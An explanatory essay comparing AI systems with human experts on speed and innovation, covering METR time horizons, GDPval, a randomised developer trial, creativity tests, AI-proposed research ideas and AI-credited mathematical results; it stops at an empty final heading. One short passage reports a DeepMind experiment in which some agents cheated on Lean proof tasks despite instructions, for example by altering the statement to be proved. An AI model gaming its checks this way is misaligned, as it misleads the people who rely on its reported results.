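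Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects this to training. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is much easier when a program can check the answer at once than when judging success is slow or difficult, as in choosing a research direction.

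### From test tasks to real work

The people METR timed were skilled but had not seen the projects before. When Kwa and colleagues used repairs to METR's own software as a test, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A task that METR rates at eight hours might therefore take someone who knows the project between half an hour and an hour and a half. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer.

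Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more broadly that the tasks are contrived and that the people who set the human times are a small, biased sample. Software scores every task, no task involves working with anyone else, and very few penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues had checked part of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones. That result is a fair answer to anyone who expects progress to stall on messy work, but Witkin still has good reason to distrust the absolute number of hours.

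The time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially in these areas too, but their lengths differed widely. METR expects horizons across all paid intellectual work to vary by factors of hundreds or thousands.

AI companies have begun to publish data on their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates that the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

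The technology writer Ramez Naam converted such data into time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Forecasters who extrapolate METR's chart from other test scores would have expected horizons 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

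The difference between contractors and insiders explains much of this gap, since researchers at these companies presumably estimate task lengths as insiders. But the largest factor in METR's small comparison is 18, well short of 33, and the messiness of real work may account for some of the rest. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This growth rate is less certain than the gap, because his figures come from a few months at two companies and OpenAI changed its method between reports.

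### What a score above experts means

Many tests measure only the share of correct answers, and several of them can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. OpenAI had people with doctorates take it, and they averaged about 70%. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra lists 96.0% for Astra and 92.6% to 94.6% for five other models.

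These scores are good evidence that the models answer advanced science questions with fixed answers better than a typical specialist does. The test doesn't measure the ability to choose a worthwhile research question or notice that an experiment has gone wrong. A scientist who scores 70% may also be far more useful in her own speciality than the average across three sciences suggests.

A test also hides differences between models once scores approach the maximum. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are 3.4 percentage points apart, or about seven questions, on the science test GPQA Diamond. But on AutomationBench, which tests routine processes in business software, Astra scores 41.4% and Fable 5 scores 17.4%.

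ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people by counting the actions they need in small, unfamiliar games whose rules are not explained. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But OpenAI had changed two settings in the software around the model, and Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard software the same day. The higher score therefore reflects the software as well as the model. The test also doesn't measure time, so a model could do very well while taking longer than a person over every move.

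### Timing a whole task

Completion time is the clock time between receiving a task and delivering a usable result. OpenAI's best-known comparison of models with experts on completion time is GDPval, published in September 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks from their own work, such as producing a legal brief or an engineering design. Other professionals then compared the models' results with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

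OpenAI announced that the best models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. In the paper, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts. They took 404 minutes on average, so the model took about four and a half minutes. This counts only the model's running time, not the time a person needs to check the result.

The paper also estimated the speed with checking included. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a result, and GPT-5's work was at least as good as the human version about 39% of the time. Suppose she tries the model once, reviews what it produces and does the task herself if it falls short:

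4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

That is 1.12 times as fast as working alone, instead of 90 times. If she keeps running the model until a result passes, the expected time falls to 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast. The 1.39 figure is probably too high, because it assumes that each retry is independent of earlier failures. METR found that GPT-5 always failed on some tasks, which suggests that many retries would be wasted. The 1.12 figure may be too low, since a flawed draft can still save an expert some work.

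A model's reliability affects how much time an expert saves more than its speed does. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on about 71% of GDPval tasks and worked more than 11 times as fast as they did. At exactly 11 times, it would take about 37 minutes a task, far longer than GPT-5 takes. By the same arithmetic, trying it once per task would still make the expert about 1.5 times as fast as working without it, because she would have less to redo than with GPT-5. Even if its results were always good enough, spending 109 minutes checking each one would limit her to at most 3.7 times her unaided speed.

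GDPval gives each model complete instructions and one attempt. Real clients change their minds, and part of many jobs is finding out what the client wants, so the test probably suits models better than ordinary work does.

The time allowed can also determine whether experts or AI agents score higher. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, tested 61 human experts and agents running the best models of the time on seven problems in machine-learning research. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time. The models are now long out of date, so the result is mainly useful as a warning against comparing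 experts and agents at a single time limit.

METR has since made a similar comparison using money. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement, so the agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a further 1% reduction took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. Each of six models could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

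METR considers the estimate of the human cost very uncertain because it relies partly on interviews with two contributors. Newer models might also do better. But the results follow the same pattern as RE-Bench, where agents did better than people on small budgets but worse on larger ones.

Some completion times are published without a human time for comparison. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI estimated from simulations that GPT-6 Astra would take about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75 minutes, with scores of 72.6% and 65.7% respectively. The score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so some of Astra's runs end without a usable result. OpenAI also writes that Astra can do many time-consuming everyday tasks "faster than you can", but it published no human times for the OSWorld tasks, and its footnote to that sentence gives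 only the source of the model's times.

How long a model works also depends on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 3.1 minutes per task at its lowest setting and 19.2 minutes at its highest. At the highest setting, it took more than three minutes to begin its answer.

A "times faster" figure can measure the speed of a program the model has improved rather than the speed at which the model works. Anthropic gives its new models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The 52-times result shows that Mythos Preview is very good at this kind of optimisation, but it doesn't show how long the model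 took or that AI research is running 52 times as fast. The task also has a clear measure of success that the model can check repeatedly while it works.

### The trial with experienced developers

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to find out how much time AI saves people. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. When allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

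The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Screen recordings showed that they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing instructions, waiting for the tools and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR did not claim that the result held for all programmers. Those in the study knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add.

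METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

By then, some programmers were declining to take part in the trial because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial missed some of the largest time savings. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year before, but called its data only weak evidence of how much.

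The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. The more lasting finding is that the programmers were wrong even about the direction of the effect after weeks of using the tools, so surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them need an independent check.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which came up earlier with the engine-design example, has an exact form. If a share *f* of a job's original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

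overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If an AI system can do eight hours of a ten-hour job 100 times faster, those eight hours shrink to about five minutes. The other two hours, spent meeting a client and waiting for an approval, stay the same, so the job takes 2.08 hours and is 4.8 times faster overall. Even if the AI took no time, those two hours would remain, so the job could never be more than 5 times faster.

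Making the AI ten times faster again would raise the overall speedup only from 4.8 to 4.98 times. Cutting the client meeting and the approval to one hour in total would raise it to 9.3 times. Past a certain point, an employer gains more from shortening the human steps than from using a faster model.

The law treats the division of the job as fixed, but AI can change it in either direction. If the client later trusts the system enough to drop the approval, the limit rises. If someone must spend an extra hour checking what the AI wrote, the ten-hour job takes 3.08 hours and the gain falls to 3.2 times. In the first developer trial, the new steps took more time than the tools saved.

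Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model told the researchers that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. However, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen only 1.9 times as fast over the previous year as they had before. METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI.

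Amdahl's law could account for the difference. If AI made about half of the research process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would run 1.9 times faster. The remaining half might be waiting for experiments to run on the company's computers. But the 12 describes the newest model, while the 1.9 is an average over a year in which most work used weaker ones. The 12 is also a self-reported estimate, the kind that proved wrong in the developer trial. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to prevent further progress, although a slow step can still limit the pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before publication, so outsiders can't yet tell how much each explanation contributes.

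## What innovation is, and how models compare with people in tests of it

Nearly all the tests in the previous section have an answer or target that someone set beforehand. Innovation is harder to test because it means producing something both new and valuable, so the result has to be something the testers don't already have. *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, defines creativity in nearly the same terms, and its examples of ideas include houses and jet engines as well as theories and stories. Each half of the definition is easy to satisfy alone. A random string of letters is almost certainly new, and a copy of a sound bridge design is valuable.

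An idea can be new to the person who has it or new to everyone. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, calls the first kind psychological creativity. She imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone mending a torn sleeve, as Shakespeare did. An idea is historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Boden was mostly interested in psychological creativity, because she wanted to explain how minds come up with ideas. Whether AI will out-innovate experts depends on historical creativity, since an expert gains little from a discovery that is already in the journals. Even psychological creativity is hard to establish for a language model, because the training text is too large for anyone to be sure it doesn't contain the idea in other words.

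Value is even harder to judge, because it varies between groups and over time, and experts can get it badly wrong. Ignaz Semmelweis's contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. Most tests of innovation rely on experts' ratings, which are probably least reliable for the most original ideas.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had not connected, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. Exploratory creativity stays within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds new things that its rules allow, as a poet does when writing a new sonnet. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the assumption that every organic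 molecule is a string of carbon atoms and proposed that benzene is a ring, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

The line between exploring and transforming is blurred because any rule change, however small, allows something that was not possible before. Someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Transformation is also rare. Boden points out that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring, so a system that only explored well could still do much of what professional scientists do.

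She thought combination would be the hardest kind for computers. A program can pair ideas endlessly, but choosing the pairs worth keeping takes an adult's general knowledge, and no program had that in 2009. Language models have since learned much of it from text, so they can propose plausible combinations in almost any field. It is less clear how well they can tell good combinations from bad ones.

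### Move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game went against what experts had learned about where to place a stone at that stage of a game. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the move completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge only a machine had.

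AlphaGo's move best fits Boden's exploratory kind of creativity, because it had always been legal and AlphaGo found it by searching. But the habits of expert players are also a conceptual space in Boden's sense, because they make some legal moves hard to take seriously. The move broke a rule of that space, and players could afterwards consider moves they would have dismissed before. That still seems too small a change to compare with Kekulé's ring, which revised what chemists thought an organic molecule could be.

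DeepMind chose the goal of winning, so some people would deny that AlphaGo was creative. Boden lists the usual arguments, including that the creativity belongs to the programmer and that a machine without desires or values can't judge what it has made. The argument about the programmer is weak here, since AlphaGo played far better than the people who wrote it. Boden gives a similar example in AARON, a program that makes coloured drawings. Its creator, Harold Cohen, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. The argument about values is partly right, because AlphaGo judged its moves by estimating how likely each was to lead to a win but had no part in deciding that winning was worthwhile.

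To Boden, whether a computer can "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer. We can recognize an innovation without answering it. Many chemists work towards goals that their employers set, and a new drug is valuable regardless of who chose the disease it treats. In practice, it matters more whether a program can check its results for success, as it can in Go and chess. Boden noted that it is easy to write a program that varies its own rules at random, but hard to define good results clearly enough for the program to select them.

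### Teaching a program's ideas to grandmasters

A machine's discovery is more useful if people can learn from it. Schut and colleagues looked for learnable concepts in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that mastered chess only by playing against itself. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. They kept a concept only if comparing AlphaZero's games with human games showed that it carried information the human games lacked, and if a second AI system could learn it from examples.

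The researchers turned these concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, a level that very few players reach. Each player solved one set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Between the first and last sets, the four players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

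These percentages come from very few puzzles. They correspond to the four players together solving about 13 of 52 puzzles before the training and 24 of 52 after it, with the last player gaining a single puzzle. All four went through the same stages, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to this type of puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied, so the final set may also have been easier.

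The players' comments are better evidence that AlphaZero had something to teach. In one concept, White uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move, which leaves a weakness that makes a later queen sacrifice work. The player who trained on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards. In another puzzle, AlphaZero plans to push the pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster followed the reasoning but still described this as "not natural".

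The players did not learn a different concept, which prioritizes gaining space over winning back a lost pawn. One player found AlphaZero's move in the first round and missed it in the last. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that people rely on general principles, such as getting the king to safety early, which AlphaZero never learned. Experts can apparently learn some of what a machine finds, but these were elite players, and the researchers had picked the concepts that seemed easiest to teach.

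### Research ideas judged on paper

In chess, the researchers could check a move against a program that plays better than anyone. Research proposals have no such standard, so Si, Yang and Hashimoto used blind review in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models come from, to write one proposal each within ten days. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and in a small check experts couldn't tell the human proposals from the agent's. Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews.

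On a ten-point scale, the reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The difference was statistically significant in each of three analyses. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 6.34 compared with 6.61, but that gap could be due to chance. The overall scores were also close, at 4.85 for the AI proposals and 4.68 for the human ones.

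The researchers probably weren't submitting their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest, so the reviewers were comparing a researcher's fairly ordinary idea with one the software had picked as among the best of thousands. People may well use models this way, since generating ideas with them takes little effort, but the result doesn't show that a model's typical idea is more novel than an expert's good one.

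The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into halves and checked whether both halves sorted the same ideas into the top and bottom quarters. The halves agreed 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same check on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, gave 72%. Reviewers' overall scores closely followed their scores for novelty and excitement but had almost no relation to their scores for feasibility, which suggests that reviewers give novelty more weight than feasibility when they judge written ideas.

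### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. People had written 19 of the ideas and AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the core method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

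| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and ended up lower on all of them. The final differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score are significant if every review counts separately, but several reviews of one paper are not independent evidence. If each idea counts once, none of the final differences is significant. The safest conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it is still unclear whether the human ideas were better.

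The scores fell in large part because reviewers could now see results. Before the experiments, they often scored an idea as though it would work. Afterwards, one reviewer noted that an AI-proposed method for more empathetic answers did little better than a basic instruction to show empathy. Others noticed that comparisons were missing or that a method needed a lot of computing power. The researchers also couldn't deliver everything in the AI proposals. Six of the proposals called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving those six out did not change the findings.

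Both experiments used a model from June 2024 and covered only ideas about prompting (finding better ways to instruct a language model), so they can't show how the models of late 2026 compare with experts. But people's tendency to overrate untried ideas, which the experiments also found, does not depend on the model. Newer models can also produce ideas that aren't useful, as they did when they designed AI tests for METR.

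*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the full range of ideas that models generate with the range in published papers, instead of rating ideas one at a time. It also cites evidence that AI reviewers focus on technical validity and give too little weight to novelty, so replacing the human reviewers with models would not obviously help. In the 2024 experiment, the best AI judge matched the human reviewers' rankings only 53% of the time.

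### The word test

Psychologists often measure something simpler, divergent thinking, which is the ability to come up with many varied ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, people write ten words that are as different in meaning as possible. Software scores the list by the average distance in meaning between the words, which it estimates from how words occur together in large amounts of text. For example, "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "theorem".

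*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's Gemini Pro scored about the same as that average. The comparison eventually included models released up to June 2025, and several of them beat the average person. None reached the average score of the top half of people, and the top tenth of people scored higher still.

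If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model can outscore three-quarters of people and still fall below that average. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the models, because the top groups contain people selected for scoring well on this same test, while each model's figure is an average over 500 attempts. An operator could also keep only a model's best lists.

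Results depend heavily on the set-up. With a high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random, GPT-4's average score beat 72% of people in the study. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) had earlier found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the same task when it always chose the most probable token. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) finds similar contradictions across studies of divergent thinking and attributes them to differences in method.

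People did better than GPT-4 on longer writing. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that their haikus and film synopses covered ideas further apart in meaning. These writers were probably more skilled than the average person who took the word test, so this again compares the model with people nearer the top of the human range.

### Why a high score may not predict innovation

The word test rewards novelty and ignores value. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, therefore compared models with two programs that involve no creativity. One picks words at random from a dictionary database, and the other uses knowledge of how to get a high score. They also devised a version of the test that accounts for whether the words are appropriate. On that version, smaller models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave more fitting but less novel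 answers. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful pushes them in this direction.

Innovation in an expert field also involves choosing among ideas and improving them. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) makes this point, calling divergent thinking "far from synonymous with creativity". A chemist who proposes a structure for benzene has to fit the measurements, a constraint that doesn't apply to listing ten unrelated words in a test.

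*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* cites research in support of the tests, in which people's divergent-thinking scores predicted their real-world creative achievement. That link need not hold for a language model. In people, a high score on the word test may go along with curiosity or wide experience, which help in creative work, but a model could reach the same score without them. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues have a similar doubt, because psychologists designed these tests around human limits such as memory.

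### When many answers are the same

Scores for single answers also don't show how often a model repeats itself. In the study of 100,000 people, the most common word was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of their lists. GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, put "ocean" in more than 90%. Any one of these lists might score well. Si and colleagues found similar repetition in research ideas. Their agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were not near-duplicates, even though the instructions listed the earlier titles and told the model to avoid repeating them.

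Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition both within and across models. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly produced versions of "time is a river", and less often versions of "time is a weaver".

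In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this. They reanalysed the time metaphors in four ways and did not find two clusters. They also object to the baseline, because Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Two poets' metaphors about time would also resemble each other more than they resemble an unrelated text. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the baseline as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some excess similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and that better prompts reliably made answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

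The word counts are stronger evidence of repetition, because people and models did the same task. They do compare thousands of different people with one model that starts afresh each time, and a person with no memory of earlier attempts might repeat words too. But a model is used in the same way when thousands of people ask it the same question. Each person sees a single answer and can't tell how many others received it. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* describes the same pattern in fiction, where a model's stories can seem creative when read singly but much alike when read together.

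### A field that relies on one model

Suppose twenty laboratories each ask the same model for 200 ideas on the same topic. If the duplication that Si and colleagues found carries over, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas will be distinct. Several laboratories may then spend a year on the same project, each believing it is original, while nobody tries the approaches that the model rarely suggests. An idea that is new to each laboratory loses its historical novelty once the first one publishes.

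How much duplicate ideas matter depends on the field. If someone can check an answer, as with a mathematical proof, one good idea is enough and the duplicates only waste effort. Duplicates do more harm where progress depends on many groups testing different explanations, as in the early study of a disease. If laboratories rely on the same model and the explanation it suggests most often is wrong, most of them will be wrong too, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

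Using the same model to select ideas could narrow the range further. Jiang and colleagues found that models' ratings of answers matched people's less well when people's own tastes differed. A model may therefore discard an unusual proposal before it reaches the few experts who would have championed it. In the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, Jay Olson, the psychologist who developed the word test, asks whether highly creative people who use these models will end up with less creative ideas.

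Laboratories can reduce the overlap by giving the model different papers and data to start from, or by writing down their own ideas before they consult it. Switching to another company's model may help less than they expect, if models are as similar as Jiang and colleagues report. Running more copies of the same model helps least, because it adds ideas much faster than it adds different ones.

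## Discoveries credited to AI systems

A confirmed discovery is better evidence of innovation than a score on a creativity test. Since 2025, companies and researchers have credited AI systems with hundreds of discoveries, but the evidence for them varies widely. To judge each one, it helps to know whether the result was new, who chose the problem, how much people contributed and who has checked it.

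In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, catalogues on a website. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". His site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had published and he had missed. The literature search was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

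Later disputes have been less clear-cut. In January 2026, OpenAI and the company Harmonic said their systems had solved an Erdős problem. According to TechSpot, some mathematicians replied that the solution resembled earlier human work and questioned whether the approach was new.

### Search by generating and testing

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for solutions by writing programs and testing them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, each encoding a possible solution to the same problem. A language model changes some of the better programs. Another program, the evaluator, scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The search can succeed even if most changes are useless, as long as the evaluator gives higher scores to the few that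 help.

One of AlphaEvolve's results is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers used throughout computing, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in schools needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

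The saving is only about 2%, but a programmer can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 arrangement of blocks and apply the method again inside each block. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the method applies at six levels, and the saving grows to about 12%. A computer can easily check the method by expanding the formulas, confirming that they give the right product and counting the multiplications.

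People chose this problem and decided how to score the answers. Users of AlphaEvolve normally supply the evaluator, a description of the problem and a simple starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, found that they spent many months adjusting these inputs. They often noticed a missing constraint only after seeing what the search produced. AlphaEvolve's search therefore accounts for only part of the time a discovery takes.

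### How many attempts it takes

Generating and testing can turn speed into discoveries even when a system nearly always fails. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

With 3,000 attempts, it rises to 95%. If an attempt takes a day, a thousand copies of the system can make a thousand attempts in one day, which would take a single copy almost three years.

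The calculation assumes that the attempts differ from one another. Only about one in twenty of the research ideas that Si and colleagues' agent generated was distinct. At that rate, a thousand attempts would include only about 50 different ones, and the chance of success would drop from 63% to 5%.

It also assumes that someone can recognize a success. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and the check wrongly accepts one failed attempt in a hundred. A thousand attempts then produce about ten false successes and one real one, so an accepted result has only about a 9% chance of being right. People have to find the false ones by hand, and running more copies of the system only gives them more results to check.

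Some systems also exploit weaknesses in how their work is checked. The Next Web reports a DeepMind experiment that set 100 agents to work on 71 conjectures written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated after being told not to. It is hard to get an invalid proof past Lean itself, but a careless set-up may let an agent change the statement it is supposed to prove or assume the answer.

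### Epoch's test on 68 open problems

Announced discoveries don't show how often these systems fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat several complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture: companies announce successes but not failures, they often leave out the cost and how much mathematicians guided the system, and it is unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

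The research organization Epoch AI built a test to address most of these complaints. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The model works without human guidance or internet access and must write a proof or disproof in Lean. A separate program accepts the answer only if it settles the exact original statement without extra assumptions.

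A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. One took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also solved a third problem in this run, but Epoch didn't count it because it cost $405, which was over the spending limit. Astra's prices were not yet public, and Epoch had set the limit using a cheaper model's prices.

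Epoch then made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved that third problem again and two new ones, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

Astra's results don't fit the calculation above, which treats repeated attempts as independent. On the five problems it solved at least once, Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, including all six on one problem and all four on another. On 56 other problems, it failed in all 172 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and six successes out of six would be almost impossible. Most problems seem to be either well within the model's reach or well outside it, and retries help mainly with the few in between.

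About three attempts per problem can't rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, though. A thousand attempts might reveal it, but at $300 each they would cost up to $300,000 per problem. Repeated successes can also rely on the same argument. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found only three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of one conjecture.

Erdős posed the oldest of the five problems in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* such numbers, the largest can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if *n* is large enough, although the proof doesn't establish how large *n* must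 be.

Nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems by August 2026, so Astra can't have copied one, as GPT-5 in effect did in 2025. It is harder to say how new its ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known methods, which would be combinational creativity in Boden's terms. They also note that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. They were confident that the five proofs are correct, but mathematicians had yet to digest them.

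The official score soon understated what AI could do. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions from any source. Many of these came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

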